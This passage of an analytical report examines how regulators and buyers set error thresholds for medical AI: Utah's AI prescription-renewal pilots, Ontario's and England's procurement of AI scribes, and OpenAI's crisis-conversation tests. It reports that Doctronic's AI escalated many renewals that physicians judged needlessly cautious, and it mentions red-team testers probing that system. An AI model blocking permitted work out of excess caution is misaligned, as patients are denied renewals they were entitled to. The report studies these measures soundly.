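The first stage is a weak filter, since a system with twice the disagreement rate of a good one still has a fair chance of passing. The second is much stronger, but by then the prescriptions have gone out. If a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% passed the first stage, a doctor would have questioned about 30 of the next 1,000 renewals, though a reviewer who spots one quickly can still phone the patient.

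The FDA accounts for chance in its limits for glucose sensors by requiring a confidence bound. If Utah wanted to be 95% confident that Legion's true agreement rate was above 98%, it could allow only one disagreement in the first 250 requests. For 99% in the second stage, it could allow four. But a good system, with a true disagreement rate of 0.5%, would fail that stricter first stage more than a third of the time. To reject bad systems without failing so many good ones, the state would need a larger sample, which would mean more work for doctors.

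### What a clean record proves

The errors that matter most are much rarer than 1%, and reviewers may not see any of them. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake in a share p of its renewals, the chance that n renewals in a row contain no such mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, a run of 250 renewals has no dangerous mistakes about 8% of the time, so a clean run of that length doesn't rule out a rate of 1%.

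By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a run of n clean reviews less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. The true rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 250 clean reviews and 0.3% after 1,000. For Nolla, if each patient had one prescription, the rate could be as high as 3% after 100 patients with a clean record and 0.6% after 500.

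To show that dangerous mistakes happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals, Doctronic would need about 30,000 reviews that find no such mistake. If reviewers found one, it would need about 47,000. Doctronic received 2,317 requests in its first nine months, and at that pace 30,000 would take nearly ten years. In the third phase, when doctors check only 5–10% of renewals, the AI would have to issue between 300,000 and 600,000 of them to produce 30,000 reviews. These counts also assume that the system stays the same. If a company changes its model after 5,000 reviews without a dangerous mistake, those reviews are weaker evidence about the new version.

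Reviews of ordinary requests therefore can't establish very low error rates in a pilot of this size. Testers could instead give the AI thousands of simulated patients, many with a dangerous drug combination or a symptom that should stop the renewal. This would be much faster and focus on the cases where a mistake could kill someone. It would miss dangers the testers hadn't thought of, so the state would still need to track what happens to real patients.

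### Doctronic's first results

In May the state published results for the pilot's first five months, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as lab results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

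A second physician then reviewed the renewals the first had objected to and considered most of them appropriate. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approves it, the rate rises from 91% to 97%. Both rates would fall short of Legion's first threshold.

The 97% is also a lenient figure, because second physicians could only overturn objections. Suppose they had also looked at the 91% and objected to 5 of every 91. Both physicians would then have approved only 86% of the renewals. (The 5 is invented, but doctors who disagree with their colleagues' objections would presumably disagree with some of their approvals too.)

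Doctronic's proposal had cited a much higher rate, from a study of 500 telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's chief executives were among the study's authors. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because planning treatment after an urgent-care visit is a different task from renewing a prescription. Even so, the gap is a good reason for a state to measure a product in its intended use instead of relying on the company's earlier research.

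Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's escalations for clinical reasons and found the other 31% too cautious. The Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients who were sent to a doctor unnecessarily, but it would also make the five-month results a less reliable guide to the retuned system's performance.

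In October, the radio station KUER published more recent findings from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September, or about a quarter, compared with 72% in the May results. The May figure may leave out people who dropped out, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list.

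Doctronic has said publicly that it has had no adverse events. By the rule of three, 600 renewals without one would still be compatible with a rate of 1 in 200. The company also has to report only the adverse outcomes it learns about. If a patient's kidneys fail on a renewed drug, the hospital that treats them may not know that an AI renewed the prescription.

### Problems with agreement as a measure

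A doctor who reviews Doctronic's decisions sees the information the AI has collected. Suppose a patient on apixaban, a blood thinner, has started taking ibuprofen. If he doesn't think of a supermarket painkiller as medication and the AI doesn't ask about it specifically, the AI will approve the renewal and the doctor will probably agree. This counts as a success in the review, although both the AI and the doctor missed a bleeding risk. Under the agreement, reviewers should also assess how accurately the AI took the patient's history, but they can hardly do that without speaking to the patient.

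The reviewers in the published results were Doctronic's own physicians. They may be honest, but their employer benefits when they agree with the AI, and they see its suggestion first. The state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare. A stronger design would have outside doctors decide each case before seeing the AI's decision.

Physicians make mistakes too, which can make a good AI look bad. If an AI never erred but reviewers wrongly objected to 2% of its decisions, it would have a 44% chance of passing Legion's first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. In Doctronic's results, second physicians overruled the first on about 6% of recommended renewals. If Legion's reviewers disagree with each other that often, no AI is likely to reach 98% unless the company allows second opinions or employs doctors who rarely object.

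An agreement rate also depends on which decisions count. Out of 100 requests, Doctronic's AI and the first physician agreed on about 66 renewals and 19 escalations, or roughly 85% if the clinical figures apply to all escalations. An AI that approved everything would have matched the physicians about three-quarters of the time, because most people who ask for a refill should get one. If only approvals count, a company can raise its score by escalating every slightly difficult case. Counting needless escalations as errors too gives the company a reason to approve more, which is riskier for patients. The Department of Commerce doesn't specify which rate Legion's thresholds use. Separate limits for wrong approvals and needless escalations would be clearer, as with missed emergencies and needless hospital visits.

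A doctor can also disagree with the AI when the patient is unlikely to be harmed. For example, a doctor might want a recent cholesterol test before renewing a statin, but a patient who gets the statin without the test will almost certainly be fine. The company has tried to account for this by rating the risk of each disagreement on a published scale. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the Office considered harm to typical users unlikely.

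These ratings are more useful than the agreement rate alone, and the state could base a threshold on them. It might accept a 5% rate of disagreements with no risk, a 1% rate with minor risk and none with serious risk, much as the FDA does for glucose sensors. The ratings would still not cover cases where the AI and the doctor make the same mistake.

### The Medical Licensing Board's demand

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without that judgement can stay on outdated treatment for years.

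The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Division and the Office replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it went out. Several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The directors noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting. They also invited the board to help review the data and future proposals.

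The state's argument is convincing for the first phase, provided the reviewing physicians take their time. It doesn't answer the board's objection to later phases, when a patient may take the drug before a doctor has looked at the case, or with no doctor ever looking at it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made this point in May in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for stronger safeguards.

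The directors also wrote that the Office could change or cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met". The signed agreement gives no values for the benchmarks, so the Office would have to decide what counts as meeting them after seeing the results, which ISO's guidance warns device makers against doing. The Office has at least been cautious so far. Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after launch, and the Office has since formed a joint working group with the board.

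### Ordinary refills as the comparator

In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record before renewing a prescription. A record can show that the patient's kidneys are getting worse, or that a hospital doctor stopped the drug last week. The list of dispensed prescriptions that Doctronic checks may not show either. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, but still serve those who decline.

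The Office's main reason for not requiring full records was that ordinary refills often involve little information too. Doctors covering for a colleague approve queues of requests with limited review, and pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. Requiring full records would hold the AI to a stricter standard than several existing ways of getting a refill. It would also exclude many people without a regular doctor, a group that includes about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Without the AI, they may stop taking their medication, and the Office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medication as prescribed.

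The Office acknowledges that this comparison has weaknesses, since a local pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and missing information matters most in long-term illness. It also concedes in the memo that little precise data exists on how closely doctors review ordinary refills. Nobody can yet calculate a threshold from current practice, therefore. The state could measure a baseline by mixing 1,000 renewals from ordinary clinics with 1,000 from Doctronic, removing the labels and asking outside doctors to judge all of them. If they also objected to 9% of the clinics' renewals, Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would look much better.

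In the same memo, the Office proposed stricter rules for certain drugs. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, would come off the list. Patients on apixaban or two similar drugs would have to answer questions about bleeding and recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, Doctronic would need a recent blood test, although the Office also wrote in the memo that the list already excludes drugs that require routine lab monitoring. These rules account for how serious an error could be, which a single agreement rate can't do because it counts a disputed vitamin refill the same as a disputed blood thinner refill.

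### Liability and the draft law

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Its agreement with Nolla banned such disclaimers from the start. It is still unclear who would pay for a mistake. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

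On 24 November 2026 the Office published draft legislation that would define "meaningful review". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and have the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, and review by a clinician with too many cases to judge each one properly wouldn't count. By this definition, patients in the second and third phases of all three pilots get no meaningful review.

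The draft would allow such systems only under a mitigation agreement, so the state would continue to negotiate thresholds with one company at a time. Whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review would count as a health care provider. Patients could sue them for malpractice, and no agreement could waive that liability. A jury might then have to decide whether a patient's care was negligent even though the AI met a 99% agreement threshold.

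## How Ontario and England buy AI note-takers for doctors

A public buyer can limit errors without a law by refusing to buy products that make too many. Ontario keeps a list of approved AI scribes, and England has a register of suppliers. Neither government has published a maximum error rate for the notes. In Ontario's scoring, accuracy counted for 4% of the points. In England, each supplier and hospital judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable. Both governments rely on doctors to read and correct the drafts, but their guidance gives no figure for how many mistakes doctors catch.

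### Ontario's test with two recordings

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors to sell AI scribes to doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and other health professionals. The arrangement began in April 2025, and the Ministry of Health pays part of the cost. Health care providers may also buy a scribe that isn't on the list. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), an audit published on 12 May, gives the fullest account of how the agency chose the vendors.

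Vendors first declared that their products met the basic requirements. Supply Ontario then gave each vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. They ran the recordings through their scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health organizations judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

All 20 approved scribes made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information that was not in the recordings, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen left out key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both. Some of these mistakes could hurt a patient months later, for example if a doctor reads "no masses found" in an old note and decides not to check for a lump.

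The scribes may do worse in ordinary use than they did in the test. Vendors signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they produced them on their own premises, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. On the other hand, every scribe processed the same two recordings, so a single unclear drug name could explain many of the 12 wrong drugs.

Two recordings are also far too few to measure an error rate. A scribe that makes a serious mistake in half of its notes has a one in four chance of getting both right. Supply Ontario would therefore have learned very little from a perfect result, but a wrong drug in one of only two notes was a strong reason to test further. The auditor reports no further accuracy tests before the agency approved the vendors.

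### How a scribe with useless notes could pass

Supply Ontario scored vendors out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371. Accurate notes were worth up to 20 points. A presence in Ontario, which included local ownership, partnerships and headquarters, was worth up to 159, or 30% of the total. Vendors could earn 53 points by accepting the agency's standard contract without changes. No criterion had a minimum score. On average, the approved vendors scored 12 out of 20 for accuracy and 405 overall.

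The table compares two invented vendors. Vendor A gets no points for accuracy and the approved vendors' average score on everything else. Vendor B writes perfect notes but has no presence in Ontario, and its other scores also match the approved vendors' average.

| Criterion | Maximum | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 0 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 0 | 20 |
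| Everything else | 351 | 257 | 257 |
| Total | 530 | 393 | 277 |
| Result (pass mark 371) | | Approved | Rejected |

Vendor A passes with 22 points to spare. Vendor B gets none of the 159 points for presence in Ontario, which is the most a vendor can lose and still pass, so it would need full marks on everything else.

The auditor recommended that Supply Ontario give accuracy, security, privacy and bias more weight in future AI purchases and set minimum scores for them. The agency accepted the minimum scores but rejected the added weight, arguing that its mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave these subjects enough.

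Minimum scores probably matter more than weights. If accuracy had counted for 20% of the points and the other criteria had shrunk in proportion, Vendor A would have scored about 327 and failed. But a vendor with nearly full marks on the other criteria could still have passed with useless notes. A minimum score for accuracy would exclude both. Supply Ontario wrote that it would introduce minimums "to ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized", but didn't mention accuracy. Neither the agency nor the auditor proposed a number. Even a minimum of 15 out of 20 would mean little until the agency decided how many points to deduct for recording the wrong drug.

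*If AI scribes were the test run*, a Healthy Debate article by Ontario doctors who use scribes, argues that the press paid too much attention to the invented information and that the agency's reliance on unverified information from vendors was the more significant finding. For example, 11 of the 20 vendors submitted no outside audit or certification of their security. The agency also had only the vendors' word that the notes in the accuracy test were typical. The auditor recommended mandatory live demonstrations, and Supply Ontario agreed to consider them.

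### The minister's two defences

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, responded that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision (105.9 The Region, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, 2026). He also told reporters that the mistakes happened while the province was deciding whether to use the scribes, not in appointments with patients (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*).

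The second defence is weak because buyers test a product to predict how it will perform with patients. The province then approved the scribes that had made these mistakes. Vendors may have improved their products since then, but the province would have to repeat the test to find out.

Review by doctors is a much better defence. A working group of the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. At the time of the audit, though, the province had no way to tell whether doctors were reviewing them. OntarioMD, one of the two organizations that judged the test notes, had issued guidelines telling doctors to check their notes, but doctors didn't have to confirm in the software that they had done so. The auditor wants AI scribes to require this confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed to explore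 with vendors whether future purchases could include it.

### Two safety cases for one scribe

The auditor presented England as a better example, partly because NHS England, which runs the health service there, had told hospitals in April 2025 to use only AI note-takers registered as medical devices. That requirement has since changed, but England also has two safety standards that apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device.

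DCB0129 is the standard for makers, and DCB0160 is the standard for hospitals, general practices and other users. Under both, the organization appoints a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer has to approve the organization's safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. The organization also keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what it has done about it.

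Suppose a scribe sometimes leaves out allergies. The maker enters this in its hazard log, estimates how likely and serious the harm could be, and perhaps adds an allergy field that the doctor must fill in if the scribe hasn't. Some risk remains, so the maker tells the hospital that doctors must read every note before they save it. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* calls this a transferred risk control. The hospital has to decide in its own safety case whether the control will work, for example in a clinic where doctors see a new patient every ten minutes.

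England's arrangement has an advantage over Ontario's guidelines because a named clinician at the hospital has to approve the claim that doctors will check the notes, and can refuse if the clinic is too busy. But the hospital and the maker each decide which risks are acceptable, so two hospitals could reach opposite conclusions about the same AI note-taker.

The standards are also old and hard to enforce. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions date from 2018. In 11 focus groups held in 2025, makers, care providers and safety officers agreed that the standards lacked rules for AI and that compliance checks were insufficient. The law only requires NHS organizations to "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since changed the law so that future versions can bind both NHS organizations and their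 software suppliers.

### A number for uptime but none for accuracy

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, tells hospitals how to choose and monitor an AI note-taker. They should ask the supplier how often the product makes errors and leaves things out, and define measures of accuracy. Once the product is in use, they should audit notes regularly and collect monitoring data independently of the supplier. They should also check that it works for patients with different accents. A pilot may last up to four months, and the supplier must still meet all the requirements during it.

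The guidance suggests 99.9% as a possible target for uptime, the share of time the system is available. That would allow a scribe to be offline for nearly nine hours a year. The guidance has no equivalent figure for accuracy, such as how often the scribe may record the wrong drug. Uptime is easier to specify because a computer can measure it automatically, while somebody has to compare a note with the conversation to find its errors.

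The register of suppliers doesn't provide an accuracy figure either. NHS England published it on 16 January 2026, according to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*. Suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their applications are complete and doesn't endorse any supplier. In its original call for applications, it asked for evidence that the product had benefited patients or staff in the kind of NHS setting proposed, and it accepted case studies. A supplier could therefore submit a case study of how much typing time its product saves without reporting how many allergies it misses.

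A hospital that wants an accuracy threshold therefore has to choose one itself. It may know better than a national body which mistakes matter in its clinics, but few hospitals have the staff to test several AI note-takers. A national test with a few hundred recordings could give all hospitals comparable results, and each could still choose its own threshold.

### When a scribe is a medical device

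On 29 July 2026, Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), clarified which AI scribes it regulates. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if it only summarizes a consultation and a clinician can correct the summary before saving it. The same applies to scribes that draft letters or suggest billing and diagnosis codes based on what people said, as long as a clinician reviews the result.

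An AI scribe is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself. Even an ordinary scribe is a medical device if its maker advertises it as a guide to diagnosis and treatment planning.

The MHRA's description of an ordinary scribe therefore includes review by a clinician, which helps keep the scribe outside medical device law. The agency doesn't require the maker to show that this review catches errors, though it ranks warnings as the weakest form of control, as ISO 14971 does.

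The change probably removed less protection than it may seem. NHS England had asked only for class I registration, which needs no outside certification, so registration didn't mean an independent organization had measured a scribe's accuracy. But makers of ordinary scribes don't have a device maker's legal duties to monitor products after release and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

The MHRA's position has some logic, because a doctor who was in the room knows what the patient said and can judge a summary of the conversation more easily than a diagnosis from software whose workings are unknown. But BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports complaints from doctors and patient advocates that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians objected in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that responsibility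 would fall on individual clinicians and hospitals. It also warned that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them.

NHS England and the MHRA confirmed in a joint letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that users remain responsible for checking what an AI scribe writes before anyone relies on it. England's health safety investigator is examining the use of scribes in hospitals, and MedDeviceGuide expects the investigator's report in summer 2027.

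### Errors per sentence and errors per note

An AI scribe can have a low error rate per sentence and still make a serious mistake in many of its notes. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report both rates in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a language model write a note for each of 25 transcripts of mock appointments with a general practitioner. They did this 18 times with different instructions and processing steps, which produced 450 notes.

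Two doctors checked every sentence in each note against the transcript. They labelled a sentence a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They also checked the transcript for clinically relevant sentences missing from the note, which they marked as omissions. An error was major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

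The researchers found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. They judged 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions to be major. The average note had about 29 sentences, so 1.47% means 0.42 hallucinations per note. The average transcript had about 110, so 3.45% means 3.8 omissions per note.

| Type of error | Total in 450 notes | Average per note |
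|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 0.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 84 | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.8 |
| Major omissions | 286 | 0.64 |

The average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage. Major hallucinations and omissions together average 0.82 per note. A vendor could advertise this software as 98.5% free of hallucinations, while a general practitioner who sees 30 patients a day would receive drafts with about 25 major errors in total, some of them probably in the same note.

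These averages include versions that no company would want to sell. In the eighth experiment, which used more precise instructions on style and structure, the 25 notes contained 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, or 0.44 major errors per note. In the fifth experiment, the software first broke the transcript down into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. Those notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, or 2.9 major errors per note. The researchers rejected this version without a further safety assessment because it made too many errors. They did not state a limit in advance, so it isn't clear how many errors they would have accepted.

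The more than sixfold difference between these two versions also matters to buyers, because a supplier can change the instructions or processing steps in an update, and last year's accuracy test may then no longer apply. In their joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA want hospitals to have contracts that let them monitor performance and fix problems when the supplier updates its AI model. Hospitals should probably ask for the same rights when the supplier changes the instructions.

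Asgari and colleagues also compared the model's notes with doctors' own, using earlier research which suggests that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. They conclude that the model's best versions made fewer major errors than people. But the figures for people include errors of every severity, so it is fairer to compare them with all of the model's errors. By that measure, the model made less than half as many false statements as people and left out about as much. This is a respectable result for a draft, although the figures come from different studies with different graders.

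The researchers had a commercial interest in the result, as the study's 2024 preprint lists all six as affiliated with Tortus AI, a London company that makes a scribe. The study also started from written transcripts, while Ontario's vendors had to process recordings. Its error rates therefore exclude transcription errors, which may be why some of Ontario's scribes recorded the wrong drug. However, language models have improved a lot since 2024, and a current model would probably do better with the same transcripts.

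### What US hospitals have to measure

The Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals in the United States, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The two organizations describe it as an "initial, high-level document". The law firm Fenwick notes in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that following it is voluntary for hospitals.

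Hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a product and looked for bias, and whether the hospital can test it locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. After buying a product, hospitals should name someone to monitor it and test its quality regularly, with closer monitoring where the risk is higher. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary in the medical journal JAMA, also includes regular bias audits and confidential reporting of safety incidents, without patients' names, to independent organizations.

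The guidance doesn't set an acceptable error rate for scribes or any other product. A hospital could follow all of it, find major errors in one in five notes, and keep using the scribe. The Joint Commission could eventually make some of these recommendations a condition of accreditation, but hospitals would still need to know which test results are good enough.

Hospitals can do the monitoring themselves or pay another company to do it, including the one that supplies their electronic records. Hiring a company helps small hospitals that can't afford to do their own monitoring. But if the records company also sells the scribe, it will be checking its own product and would have a reason to count a missing symptom as minor.

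Contracts can also determine who pays for mistakes. NHS England warns that NHS organizations may remain liable for claims because they can't hand over their duty of care to a supplier. A contract can make the supplier share the cost, and is a good place to set an acceptance threshold. For example, a hospital could reserve the right to cancel if an audit of 100 notes finds more than five with a major error.

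A basic local test could be fairly small. If a hospital compared 59 drafts with recordings of the consultations and found no major error, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of drafts contained one. At ten minutes per draft, this would take a clinician about ten hours. But the scribe in the London study would probably have failed within the first few drafts, even in its eighth version. A strict limit on errors in drafts would rule out a product like that, so a hospital that wanted to use it would have to apply the limit to notes after a doctor had corrected them.

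### Whether a doctor's check works

The number of errors left after review depends on the share that doctors catch. If drafts contain 0.82 major errors each and doctors catch 90% of them, about one major error remains in every 12 notes. If they catch half, about two remain in every five notes. None of the official documents from Ontario, England or the US gives the share that doctors actually catch.

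Doctors probably catch hallucinations more often than omissions. A doctor may notice an invented blood test in the note because they didn't order one. To notice that the patient's suicidal thoughts are missing, the doctor has to remember the conversation and compare it with the note. In the London study, 77% of major errors were omissions. If doctors caught 90% of major hallucinations but only half of major omissions, one major error would remain in every three notes, and nearly all of the remaining errors would be omissions.

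Careful checking also uses some of the time a scribe is supposed to save. If the scribe saves three minutes of typing and a proper check takes two, the doctor gains only a minute per patient. A doctor who is running late can save more time by skimming. Some hospitals may use the saved time for extra appointments, which would leave even less time for checking.

Better drafts could make doctors check less carefully, because people pay less attention when they rarely find anything wrong. Suppose one scribe makes 0.8 major errors per note and doctors catch 80% of them, while a better scribe makes 0.2 but doctors catch only 20%. Both leave 0.16 major errors per note after review, but a hospital that measures only drafts would conclude that the second scribe had made its records four times safer. These catch rates are invented, and the real drop in catch rate might be much smaller.

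Ontario's auditor recommends requiring doctors to click a button to confirm that they have read the note. This would make it clearer who is responsible, and might remind some doctors to read the note. But a click doesn't show how carefully they read it, and a doctor who clicks the button 30 times a day may soon do so automatically. The requirement could also make it easier to blame the doctor for an error that the buyer knew the scribe was likely to make.

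Hospitals could simulate consultations, give doctors draft notes with known errors, ask them to work at their normal speed and count how many errors they correct. Or they could compare a random sample of saved notes with the original recordings. The second method measures the residual error rate in real use, but it requires hospitals to keep some recordings, which patients may not want. Either method would also show whether doctors who use an AI scribe end up with better notes than doctors who type their own, which is arguably the most useful comparison for a buyer.

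If doctors turned out to miss many errors, a buyer could ask for stronger controls than an instruction to read the note. An AI scribe could highlight every drug, dose and allergy and prevent the note from being saved until the doctor had confirmed each one. It could also compare the drugs in the note with the prescription in the patient's electronic record. If the prescription was in the same computer system, that comparison could have caught many wrong drugs like those in Ontario's test without relying on the doctor's memory. Missing mental health details would be much harder to catch this way, because there is often no other record to compare them with.

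## Chatbot companies and users in mental distress

When a user tells ChatGPT that they want to die, no clinician reads the reply before the user does. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, decides what counts as a good reply, builds the tests, grades the model and judges whether the score is good enough for release. The FDA has no part in these decisions. Its advisers discussed mental health chatbots in November 2025, but only those that count as medical devices. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic publish test results for these conversations, usually compared with those of an earlier model.

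### Small shares of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the most detailed public estimates of how often users show signs of a crisis. For illustration, the last column of the table applies OpenAI's percentages to the 1.2 billion weekly users the company reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week if 1.2 billion people use it |
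|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The shares may have changed in a year, and the 1.2 billion may include people who use only other OpenAI products. The rows also overlap because one person can show several of these signs.

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show how many such messages a person at risk sends.

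Events this rare are also hard to count, because false alarms can outnumber correct flags even when the detector is fairly accurate. AI graders that look for rare errors have the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially. But even a true share of only 0.1% would mean more than a million people a week.

### From 77% to 91% on hard cases

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It tested the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader compared the replies with the company's own description of desired behaviour. The updated model complied in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the August version. On conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, compliance rose from 27% to 92%.

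OpenAI published other scores for the same two models on the same day in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.) The addendum reports two self-harm tests. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in conversations where users express an intent to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions. The August model's failure rate on self-harm was about 13%, 20% or 23%, depending on the test, so anyone setting a maximum, such as 15%, would first have to choose a test.

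The psychosis test didn't exist when OpenAI released the August version, so the company couldn't have held the model to a threshold on it. When OpenAI later ran the test, the model failed nearly three-quarters of the hard cases. OpenAI has since added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests.

OpenAI also estimates that the update reduced non-compliant replies about suicide by 65% in real use, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. The rate after the update would be the closest thing to a residual error rate, because real users get the model with all its safeguards. OpenAI presumably has an estimate of that rate, since it could hardly have calculated the reduction without one.

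### Why 9% of 1.8 million is the wrong sum

There is no sound basis for multiplying the model's 9% failure rate by the 1.8 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week and concluding that 162,000 of them get a bad reply.

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to make its models fail, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. If 2% of real conversations about suicide were as hard as the test, and the model failed in 9% of those and 0.1% of the rest, the overall failure rate would be about 0.28%. That would affect about 5,000 people a week if each had one conversation. If half of real conversations were that hard, it would affect about 82,000. Both cases are hypothetical, and outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

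The units don't match either. The 9% is a share of test cases, while the 1.8 million are people, and one person may have several conversations a week with dozens of replies in each. Multiplying the two figures ignores this repeated use, which makes the result too low. The test cases were also chosen to be hard, which makes it too high, and the two errors may not cancel out.

Non-compliant replies also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. One may only leave out a crisis line's number, while another may agree with a user that their family would be better off without them.

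### Clinicians who disagree about a good reply

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with this work. Some wrote ideal replies, and psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies from different models. On suicide and self-harm, they found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, an older model. But when several experts rated the same reply, they agreed on whether it was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

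Agreement of 71% can be barely better than chance, depending on how often the clinicians reject replies. Two clinicians who each rejected half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, but if each rejected a fifth, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). OpenAI describes the reliability as fair.

Some of this disagreement is probably reasonable. If a user writes that everything feels pointless, one psychologist may want the chatbot to give a crisis number immediately. Another may think a phone number at this stage sounds dismissive, and the chatbot should first ask whether the person is thinking about suicide. A company has to choose one approach, or accept both, before it can calculate a compliance rate. Using an automated grader doesn't avoid that choice, because somebody has to write the grading criteria.

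As with Utah's agreement thresholds, this disagreement would make it almost impossible to meet a requirement that 99% of replies satisfy a clinician. A more workable limit would apply only to replies that nearly every clinician rejects, such as encouraging a suicide plan or confirming a user's delusion that their neighbours are a danger to them. That limit could be very low, and companies could then have more freedom with replies that divide experts.

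### OpenAI's 2026 tests

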